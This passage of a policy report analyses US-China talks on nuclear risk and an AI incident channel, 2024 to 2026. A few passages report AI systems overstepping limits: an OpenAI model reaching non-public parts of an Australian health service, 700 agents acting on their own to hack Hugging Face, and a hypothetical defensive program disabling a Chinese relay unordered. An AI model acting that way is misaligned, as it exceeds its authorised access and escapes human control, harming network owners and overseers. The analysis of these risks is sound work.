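The promise is consistent with most of what Chinese officials had argued. Talking about risks does not reveal where missiles are or make American patrols near the Chinese coast safer. The dialogue also came after two friendly summits, consistent with the argument that trust must come first. Beijing's condition about key interests is harder to reconcile with the promise, because the embassy had repeated it only five weeks earlier and Washington announced no new concession on Taiwan in between. Beijing may have decided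 that Trump's delay in approving the Taiwan arms package was enough, or that a dialogue without obligations did not have to meet the condition.

Three-way talks also have advantages for China. Russia shares China's objections to Golden Dome, so American negotiators would face two governments asking about missile defence. The proliferation half of the agenda could also let the three governments spend much of the time on other countries' weapons and hardly mention their own, much as happened at the Monterey conference after 2001. Washington would probably raise Iran and North Korea. Beijing could raise Japan, which Li Chijiang all but named in October when, Xinhua reported, he accused a non-nuclear state of accumulating plutonium with no credible civilian use.

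Wang Yi told reporters on the day of the summit that the leaders had agreed to prevent conflict and confrontation, and he described the meeting as a model for relations between major countries, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026). Wang also promised that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, but Xinhua's report does not mention the nuclear dialogue.

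Most of the public news about what followed came from Moscow, and it was discouraging. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or among all three countries. The newspaper Kommersant reported that he thought the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, but that it would be rash to define stability only in terms of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the foreign ministries would continue the work. The Russian news site Life.ru reported that no three-way consultations were planned yet, though the ministries could arrange them on their own.

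Ryabkov's remarks suggest that Moscow could delay the dialogue even if Beijing is willing. Washington and Moscow held three meetings on strategic stability under Biden. Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they have not resumed.

Earlier promises by American and Chinese presidents had mixed results. The hotline that Clinton and Jiang agreed on in 1997 was working within a year. General Jing's visit, which Bush and Hu agreed on in 2006, never took place, and the discussions that Sullivan announced in 2021 produced one meeting after two years. The hotline was a specific piece of equipment to install, whereas the 2021 discussions had no fixed subject. The Shenzhen dialogue starts with much the same problem. A narrower first task, such as arranging notice of space launches, would give officials something they could finish, and China already gives Russia such notice.

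## Proposals on AI and nuclear weapons and the Chinese response

Chinese diplomats describe the dangers of military AI in much the same words they use about missile defence. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, warning that doing so could lead them to miscalculate, undermine strategic mutual trust and damage global strategic balance and stability.

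Militaries could use AI in nuclear command and control to search satellite data for missile launches, draft options for a commander or defend the communications network against intruders. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to these systems, which could leave people less time to think in a crisis.

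### What Beijing has put in writing

China submitted the 2021 paper to United Nations talks on conventional weapons. In it, China asked governments to keep weapon systems under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and avoid using risky technologies too early. China also called for an end to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, presumably meaning American restrictions on exports to China.

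Four years later China's State Council Information Office gave military AI its own section in the November 2025 white paper. It said that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and that human beings, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. It also wanted humans to control weapon systems to prevent the systems from taking "unauthorized actions". The arms-race promise resembles China's promise never to compete in numbers of warheads, and both are weak because they set no limit that outsiders could check.

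Neither the 2021 paper nor this section of the white paper mentions nuclear weapons. Both texts mainly offer what Chinese officials call transparency of intentions. An American planner can learn from them that Beijing wants people in charge, but not whether AI helps run China's warning system. The white paper mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response. AI would be useful for these, but China's use of it there is only an inference.

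Officials have since added little detail. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and make miscalculation more likely. It also notes that the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. Diplomats who have spent years answering American requests for nuclear transparency will therefore probably use many of the same arguments when they answer requests about AI.

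### Five kinds of proposal

American and Chinese experts have proposed measures that would require very different amounts of disclosure. Chinese officials have rarely commented on individual proposals, so the last two columns of the table are mostly inference.

| Proposal | What a state must reveal | Who gains more | Most relevant Chinese argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration of human control | Its intentions | Both sides about equally | Openness about intentions matters most |
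| Notice of AI incidents | That a system failed, and roughly what it affected | The side with more vulnerable weapons | Trust must come first |
| Disclosure of AI in warning and command | Which systems an enemy might deceive | The stronger side | Transparency helps the stronger side |
| Shared testing standards | Its methods | The side with less testing experience | Washington should not set the rules alone |
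| Dedicated crisis line | Nothing until someone uses it | The side with more vulnerable weapons | Guardrails encourage risk-taking |

### Declarations of human control

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then extend it to other strategic weapons.

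China would concede almost nothing by making such a declaration, because it reveals no military facts and suits Beijing's preference for openness about intentions. Other governments would also concede little. Perry World House observes that they have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon by itself, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

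Defining human control is harder. Suppose a program studies radar data, puts the likelihood of an attack at 90 per cent and lists three responses for a president who has four minutes to choose. A human makes the decision, but the software has supplied nearly everything the decision rests on. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, argues that the problem goes well beyond "controlling the button" because militaries embed AI at many points in a system of people and machines.

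Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by these terms or where they stand. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. This is a sensible precaution, given the two governments' experience with "strategic stability".

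Jiang made that suggestion in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), which also contains proposals by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow there. Both belong to an expert dialogue that Brookings and a Tsinghua research centre have run since 2019. Sisson proposed that only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. According to Baptista and Chen, neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

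These red lines cover only attacks that a machine starts, so an American general could still order a cyberattack on China's nuclear command. Jiang goes further in the policy brief *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* and suggests that the two countries explore commitments not to attack each other's AI systems in nuclear command at all.

*What is nuclear order?* (Jiang 2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes an American strategy known as "left of launch", which aims to disable an enemy's missiles before launch, partly by hacking them. A promise to give up such attacks would help China more, because it would weaken American damage limitation, as Chinese scholars have long wanted. Washington would probably resist it for the same reason. Neither side could easily verify the promise, because malicious code can lie dormant for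 years.

Jiang's brief also suggests banning unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons. A ban would have a more definite effect than another statement of principle, since it would rule out a whole type of weapon. Russia would probably object, because it has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

### Notice of AI incidents

The AI incident channel of September 2026 is meant, roughly, to let one government tell the other when an AI system it owns has malfunctioned in a way that might look like an attack. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of enforcement and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged.

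Qi has described most precisely what such a channel could carry. In Qi's view, its job would be to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to solve the crisis or settle who is to blame. A message would follow a short template:

- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
- any signs that someone had faked it
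- what the sender has done to stop it spreading.

None of this reveals where a missile is, so the case for nuclear secrecy barely applies. Still, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American proposal for incident notices as a move from "opaque to more transparency". For decades, Chinese arms control officials have resisted demands phrased that way, and they may fear that each notice will bring requests for more detail. A fixed template would help by limiting what the other side could ask for.

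The argument that trust must come first is more relevant, but some of its supporters have become more flexible. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that helps to run the expert dialogue, called rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward" in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). Ten months later, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao asked only for a minimum of mutual confidence and for no new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks.

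The later position is easier to defend. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue depends on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. The hotline between Washington and Moscow had the same basis. Even in 2025, Xiao wanted official channels to stay open during a crisis. That is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that trust must come first, or with Beijing's refusal to take the American call about the balloon.

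Xiao also sees a practical difficulty, because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while only governments have the authority to handle a national crisis. Xiao therefore suggests that the relevant agencies begin by naming emergency contacts, who could later become part of a fuller crisis system. Agencies can name contacts while revealing almost nothing, but the contacts will be of little use if they do not understand the failing system.

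### Disclosing where AI is used

A government could also disclose which parts of its warning and command systems depend on AI. Its rival would then know, for example, whether a person checks a missile warning before it reaches national leaders, and might worry less about an accidental launch.

The argument that transparency helps the stronger side applies most clearly to this proposal. If an attacker knew that a Chinese program identified missile launches by their heat, it could try to feed the program false data or disguise its own missiles. Fooling the American warning system would also be dangerous, but American submarines could still retaliate. China would have fewer weapons to retaliate with if its warning system failed.

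Two Chinese scholars, Sun and Jiang, doubt that transparency about AI and nuclear weapons will come easily. Sun expects mutual transparency to be difficult in the near term because the systems are so sensitive, verification is hard and the two sides lack strategic trust. Jiang writes that China has traditionally kept transparency low to strengthen its deterrent and that emerging technologies are hard to verify. Software is harder to inspect than missile silos because engineers can change it overnight. American planners would probably be just as unwilling as their Chinese counterparts to publish details of such systems.

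Some approaches would reveal less. Sun suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and looking for the risks of AI at each one. Experts could do this for an invented country without discussing any real system. Where governments cannot negotiate, Jiang recommends that each conduct its own "fail-safe" review, searching its nuclear forces for ways that an error or accident could cause disaster. A government could keep its findings secret. The review might make its weapons safer, but it would do little to reassure a rival.

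Each government could also say where it does not use AI. None of these scholars proposes this, but it follows from their ideas. A government might promise that no AI program helps to authenticate a launch order, which would tell an attacker very little and make the principle of human control more specific. The list of excluded uses would have to be short, because Sun thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that some uses could be beneficial.

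### Shared testing standards

Governments could agree on how to test AI systems without disclosing the systems. For example, they might both require developers to test warning programs on meteor trails, sunlight reflected from clouds and deliberately falsified data before putting them into service. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles.

Perry World House argues that AI agreements have an advantage over older kinds of arms control. Because much AI began in private companies, its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. It also responds to the objection that AI changes too fast for agreements to last, arguing that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could govern capabilities that will still be changing for years. This seems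 right for warning systems, which militaries adopt cautiously, but less so for cyber tools that they can update in a day.

Some American and Chinese experts have similar ideas for cooperation on AI testing. The Center for American Progress, a research institute in Washington, proposed in September 2026 that the two countries set up a working group on testing. Xiao wants a joint technical group to meet regularly and thinks the two sides could agree on how to evaluate models and what tests to expect before their release. For military systems, Qi suggests "limited and localized" sharing of testing practices and safety-related information about algorithms, perhaps later.

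The main Chinese worry is who writes the standards. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal exchanges of evaluation methods and incident reports, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. But Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that the United States had defined alone.

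That is a reasonable condition, and a group that drafted the tests jointly could meet it. Sharing methods is more awkward, because tests that make a rival's AI safer may also make its armed forces more capable. This trade-off is mostly a good one for early warning, since American cities would also be safer if China's warning software stopped mistaking clouds for missiles. It is much worse for targeting software, so an agreement would have to specify which systems it covered.

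### A dedicated crisis line

Jiang's September proposals include a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The Center for American Progress has proposed a similar "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, has for several years promoted CATALINK, a backup network that would let the leaders of nuclear-armed states exchange messages if their ordinary communications failed. It would be valuable if an AI incident had damaged those communications.

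Applied to AI, the seat-belt argument would be that a hotline encourages commanders to release autonomous cyber programs because they could use it to explain away an accident. This is an inference from what Chinese officials say about ships and aircraft. The argument is less persuasive for AI because American patrols take place near China and not the other way round, whereas both countries can send programs into each other's networks, so the hotline would protect both.

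A more serious concern is that China might not answer a crisis call. According to Baptista and Chen, the scholar Carla Freeman doubts the value of the existing military crisis line. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". China's State Council Information Office describes command of the nuclear forces as highly centralised under the Central Military Commission. Centralisation helps prevent an unauthorised launch, but probably makes a quick reply less likely.

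The two governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what duty officers may send without asking permission. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow already handle routine notices in much this way. Officers could fill in most of Qi's template from technical records, without making political judgements. But Beijing would still have to let fairly junior people tell Washington that something had gone wrong.

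### Minutes to judge an attack

Baptista and Chen report that experts on both sides fear an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing with only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The details and numbers below are invented to show what a notice would do.

During a confrontation over Taiwan, an American program that defends military networks traces an intruder to a relay station in China and disables the station without being ordered to. The relay also carries messages to a Chinese missile brigade, so Beijing loses contact with the brigade. Chinese defensive software then strikes back automatically, and Washington sees what looks like a Chinese cyberattack.

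If China's communications were cut, Beijing would have to consider that a US strike on its nuclear forces might have begun, because cutting communications would be a sensible first step. A missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine might arrive sooner. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so its first response would probably be to fit warheads and send launchers into hiding. American satellites might see this, and Washington would then have a few minutes to decide what China was preparing to do.

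In a notice, the United States could say when the interference began, that it affected military communications, that the program was American, that there was no sign of fakery, and that operators had shut it down. The notice would also reveal that an American program could get into a sensitive Chinese network, which might help Chinese engineers find out how. In this case, the United States would give away the more valuable secret. If China called first, its complaint would confirm that the relay was important. China could disclose less by asking Washington to stop all activity against networks in a large region.

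Suppose that before the incident Beijing saw a 1 per cent chance of an American attack that day. Suppose also that an attack would have a 90 per cent chance of starting with this kind of interference, and that without an attack there would be a 2 per cent chance of an accident causing it. Once the link fails, the chance that an attack has begun rises to about 31 per cent.

If there were a channel and Washington used it to send a prompt notice after 80 per cent of real accidents, how much a notice reassured Beijing would depend on how often an attacker would send a false one.

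| Chance that an attacker would send a false notice | Chance of an attack, given a notice | Chance of an attack, given silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 40% | 19% | 58% |
| 80% | 31% | 31% |

In the last row, the notice gives Beijing no evidence of good intent, because an attacker would send one as readily as an honest government. This is the best argument for putting trust first. But Washington can back up the notice with an action that Beijing can check, such as restoring the link within minutes. An attacker who did that would give up much of the advantage of cutting the link, so Beijing would have good reason to believe the notice even if it didn't trust Washington in general.

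More surprisingly, silence in the first two rows makes Beijing more suspicious than it would be without a channel, because it expects an innocent government to use one. In Schelling's model, if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a government attacks once its suspicion passes 50 per cent. Beijing's suspicion is below that threshold without a channel, at 31 per cent, but silence raises it to 58 and 67 per cent in these two rows. The channel would still help in most accidents, since a notice would usually arrive. But an unreliable channel could make the remaining accidents more dangerous, so it matters a great deal whether somebody is on duty.

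If the incident were reversed, and a Chinese program disrupted an American warning station while nobody in Beijing replied for hours, Washington would be alarmed. But it could wait, because its submarines would survive almost any attack. Beijing could not be as confident that its own forces would survive. A prompt notice would therefore be worth more to China than to the United States, which is nearly the opposite of the usual argument about transparency. But Beijing cannot expect to keep receiving such notices if it never sends any.

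The channel could also affect only what people decided after a first exchange of attacks, because two defensive programs could complete that exchange in seconds, before anyone picked up a telephone. Jiang's red lines and Sisson's requirement for human authorisation are meant to prevent the exchange by stopping such programs from attacking.

### Whether China is the weaker side in AI

A Chinese official would find it harder to claim a large, permanent disadvantage in AI than in nuclear weapons. AI capability cannot be counted the way warheads can, and Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American systems. However, good commercial models do not prove that China's military uses AI equally well, and outsiders know little about either country's secret programs.

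Secrecy also protects nuclear weapons and AI differently. An attacker who learns where a missile is can destroy it, but location matters less for an AI model because it can have copies in many places. Revealing how a military AI program works may instead help an enemy deceive it. That danger depends mostly on how good the program is, and even a country with a superior AI industry could field one that is easy to fool.

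The weaker-side argument does apply where AI threatens the nuclear forces themselves. Jiang warns that AI could help satellites find hidden weapons and help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, which would hurt states with small arsenals most. Qi fears the stronger side would then be tempted to destroy the other's deterrent, while the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

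In the earlier example of an invented country with 20 known launchers and ten hidden ones, an attacker destroys each launcher it finds with a probability of 95 per cent. If an AI program found each hidden launcher half the time, the attacker would have only about one chance in 5,000 of escaping retaliation. If the program found each one nine times in ten, the chance would rise to about 7 per cent. The first figure is probably too low, because a program that learned to see through one launcher's camouflage might see through the others' too. A Chinese planner therefore has good reason to worry about American AI, but this is a reason to hide launchers better and has little to do with sending notices about accidents.

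Many Chinese objections to AI proposals concern technological development and trade rather than military weakness. In the 2021 paper, Beijing defended every country's right to technological progress, and it still argues that safety should not become a pretext for restricting trade in technology. Cai warns against using AI security to justify limits on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Washington has a similar concern about losing ground, and Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Incident notices and crisis lines do not slow research, so they are probably easier for both governments to accept than limits on AI itself.

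They may also fit the 2026 formula. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, published on the day Trump arrived in Beijing, named AI as an area where the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability". Yet by early September, as Xiao complained, Beijing had not set out a public agenda for its AI talks with Washington, which left Americans to shape much of the discussion. Chinese officials who dislike American frameworks could publish their own version of Qi's template and ask Washington to respond to it.

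## The official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI in two periods. In 2024, diplomats and security officials met once, and the two presidents later agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026, trade negotiators took over the subject. Beijing accepted an incident channel within a week after the American proposal became public.

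### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The American side said afterwards that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said that it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology.

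Each side brought a complaint that the other would not resolve at the meeting. American officials had said beforehand that US technology controls were not up for negotiation. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The presidents went a little further in Lima that November, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. The statement does not cover the warning programs that would inform that decision.

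### From Beijing to New York

The next opportunity for talks came at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments had agreed to a new round of talks but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026) say in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the idea came up in May but was not formalised. The leaders probably agreed in principle and left the rest to officials.

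Some American arguments for talking were unlikely to appeal to Beijing. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said in May that Washington could hold the talks because "we are in the lead". In July Jeannette Chu, who had handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue would show Washington where Chinese AI was going, and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu no longer speaks for the government, but a Chinese official who thinks transparency helps an adversary look for weaknesses could cite the remark as strong evidence.

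Relations over AI were also getting worse. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models and said Beijing probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was still willing to discuss the dangers both countries faced.

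Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the two sides had set up an AI dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

The Chinese account was much shorter. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end of a report on trade and does not mention the American proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal and that the talks had left out export controls on chips. Those controls were the subject of Beijing's main complaint in Geneva.

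On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting did not count as the first under this mechanism because diplomats had run it.

### The two governments' texts

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel in Washington that week. The quotations in the first four rows of the table come from the White House and from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of outcomes. The last row draws on what Bessent and Xi said about the talks.

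| | Washington | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Purpose | More transparency and fewer misunderstandings | Preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control |

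The first four rows are so alike that the negotiators must have worked from one text and changed the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces "super intelligence" to Trump's dislike of the term "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept "AI" in its own list.

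The difference in wording is probably only stylistic, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could still lead to disputes over what the channel covers. If a simple program at a radar station mistook a flock of birds for missiles, a Chinese official could call that an AI incident, while an American lawyer might doubt that the program was "super intelligence".

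The two governments' stated purposes differ more. Bessent spoke of moving from "opaque" to more transparent, which suggests that each government would explain what its own systems had done. Xi, in the Chinese account that Lonergan quotes, spoke of working together to "prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". China could do much of that work without disclosing anything about its own systems. If criminals used an AI model to rob banks in both countries, for instance, the two governments could share evidence about the criminals without revealing anything about their own software. Washington had used the word "misuse" in Geneva in a complaint against China, but by 2026 Beijing was using it to describe a joint task.

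By November the American position had moved closer to the Chinese one. In a New York speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Beijing had publicly agreed to discuss risks and benefits but had not listed testing as a topic.

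### What the channel leaves undecided

The September texts contain almost nothing about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report, or what each should do after a warning.

There are several definitions of an incident. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, and later of serious incidents involving a country's "SI models". Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media account, was mainly about models that escape or get out of control. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory and did no damage would fit the Chinese description but perhaps not Bessent's. A cyberattack that criminals planned with a properly working model would threaten national security without any loss of control.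 A fault in a missile-warning program might fit none of the definitions, although it is one of the accidents that nuclear specialists fear most.

An AI hotline is harder to staff than the Cold War hotlines were, because companies own most of the advanced models. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a similar model got into a hospital network in Shanghai, the company would have to notice, decide to tell Washington and reach the right agency. That agency would have to judge the incident serious and contact someone in Beijing who understood the message. Neither government has said who any of these people are. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the private sector's absence a major gap.

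No published text requires the receiving government to answer a warning. Even a bare acknowledgement would be useful, because the sender would know that somebody had read the warning. Without one, Washington might mistake a technical fault in the channel for deliberate silence, given Beijing's record of refusing calls.

Yuyuan Tantian's article calls for the two governments to agree on much firmer rules, covering which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Its reasoning is partly scientific, that without these reports there would be no collection of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The account is not an official negotiator, but someone on the Chinese negotiating side told it that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

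In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before the two governments negotiate detailed duties to disclose. This is more likely to produce results soon, but it would help less in an emergency, when each government would need to already know what to expect from the other.

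The published texts also do not say whether the channel covers military or nuclear systems. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions the promised memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces separately from the eight agreed outcomes. Perhaps the governments intend to report military accidents through the armed forces and civilian ones through the new channel, but some AI incidents may be both military and civilian. If a company's model escaped and damaged a Chinese military network, officials on each channel could reasonably assume that the other was handling it. In the earlier example of an American program that cuts off a Chinese missile brigade, the military line would be the obvious choice, but the September text on AI incidents would give the officers no instructions.

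### The November exchange

By 17 November the two governments had announced no date for the exchange due that month. Bessent had said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders discussed AI there on the 19th. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session in November. On the 24th, a caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next round as due in November.

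Bessent reported the clearest result from Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xi's reported words were more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says he wanted the two countries to communicate about AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

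If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is wider than the one in Lima, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. It is also looser, because nobody has defined human involvement or a "major" operation. In another version of the remark, Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", which leaves some doubt about who would be deciding. A defensive program that disabled a single relay station would probably not count as a major operation, so the agreement would not prevent an accident like the one in the earlier example.

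The Lima commitment is also more authoritative, since both governments put the same principle in writing at the time. Beijing would have little reason to dispute Bessent's version, which fits what China has said about human control since 2021. But he gave it in a television interview, and a military planner needs more than that to know what the other side has promised.

None of this settled how the incident channel would work. But Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their countries' relationship, which could supply some of the missing details. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

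Wider AI rules are less likely. Yuyuan Tantian wanted more countries to have a voice, but at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Why Beijing accepted the channel

The terms and setting of the agreement are well documented, but Chinese officials have said little about why they agreed, so their motives must mostly be inferred. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports how Beijing described the dialogue a few days after the Washington summit, but that description could apply to almost any technical exchange.

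One possible reason is that a political agreement came first. Xi and Trump adopted their formula for the relationship in May, and it heads the September list that includes the AI channel. Chan thinks Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. Such approval would also explain how Beijing went from silence on 20 September to acceptance a few days later, with so few details settled.

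The talks had approval from the top, but there was little trust over AI. Beijing accepted the channel less than three weeks after American agencies had accused Chinese firms of theft. On 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Xiao Qian had asked Washington to avoid this kind of step before talks, but Xi still called for closer communication on AI risks.

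Not all Chinese experts think trust must come first. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the notification mechanism requires only that both sides acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, said in the same article that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Both could be right, because the governments have agreed to the channel but have not yet published any of its substance.

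The terms may also have helped, because they are the same for both countries and, as Lonergan points out, include no means of enforcement or verification. Xinhua reported that when Wang Yi explained "reciprocity" in September, he included addressing each side's concerns "on an equal basis". He was describing the whole relationship, so this is only indirect evidence about the channel.

Equal terms are also easier to accept when the two sides are close in strength. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by October. But not everyone in China is satisfied with the voluntary terms, and Yuyuan Tantian asked for deadlines and consequences.

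China's commerce ministry said that the two sides discussed AI in their economic talks. Beijing had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 and in October 2026 was still telling Washington to create better conditions for them. Trade talks, meanwhile, were in their eighth round. By discussing AI in the trade talks, Beijing could accept something very like a risk-reduction measure without ending its suspension. No official has given this as the reason, but it fits the evidence well. The drawback is that Bessent's and He's teams are unlikely to know much about missile warnings.

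The published terms also require no disclosure about nuclear forces. This probably made them easier for Beijing to accept, but it cannot be a sufficient reason. Beijing has not promised to notify Washington of space launches, even though doing so would not expose any hidden missile either.

A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants the warnings. Chow reports that concern about AI rose in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually capable of carrying out cyberattacks, in April. In July, according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network in the same way, Beijing would badly want to know whether the breach was an accident or an attack.

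Much of the duty to report AI incidents would fall on the United States as long as the most alarming known incidents involve American models. That may be why a Chinese state-media account has called for strict rules on AI notifications, while Chinese diplomats describe notifying others of a missile test as a goodwill gesture.

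## Competing explanations of Chinese reluctance

Beijing's different attitudes to AI warnings and missile notices suggest that it may decide what it wants first and then find a principle to justify it. Scholars disagree about how far this is true. If ideas such as the value of secrecy and the need to build trust first cause Chinese reluctance, one would expect officials to follow them sometimes even when it is inconvenient. If officials only use these ideas to justify decisions made for other reasons, one would expect them to drop the ideas when Beijing's interests change.

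Some of the explanations below are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about what China will do as its arsenal grows.

### What the test bans taught

In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, published in *International Security*, Wu (2025) argues that China has its own arms control tradition, which puts building weapons ahead of reassuring other countries. The tradition began with American nuclear threats during the Korean War, after which China decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also threatened China during the border crisis of 1969.

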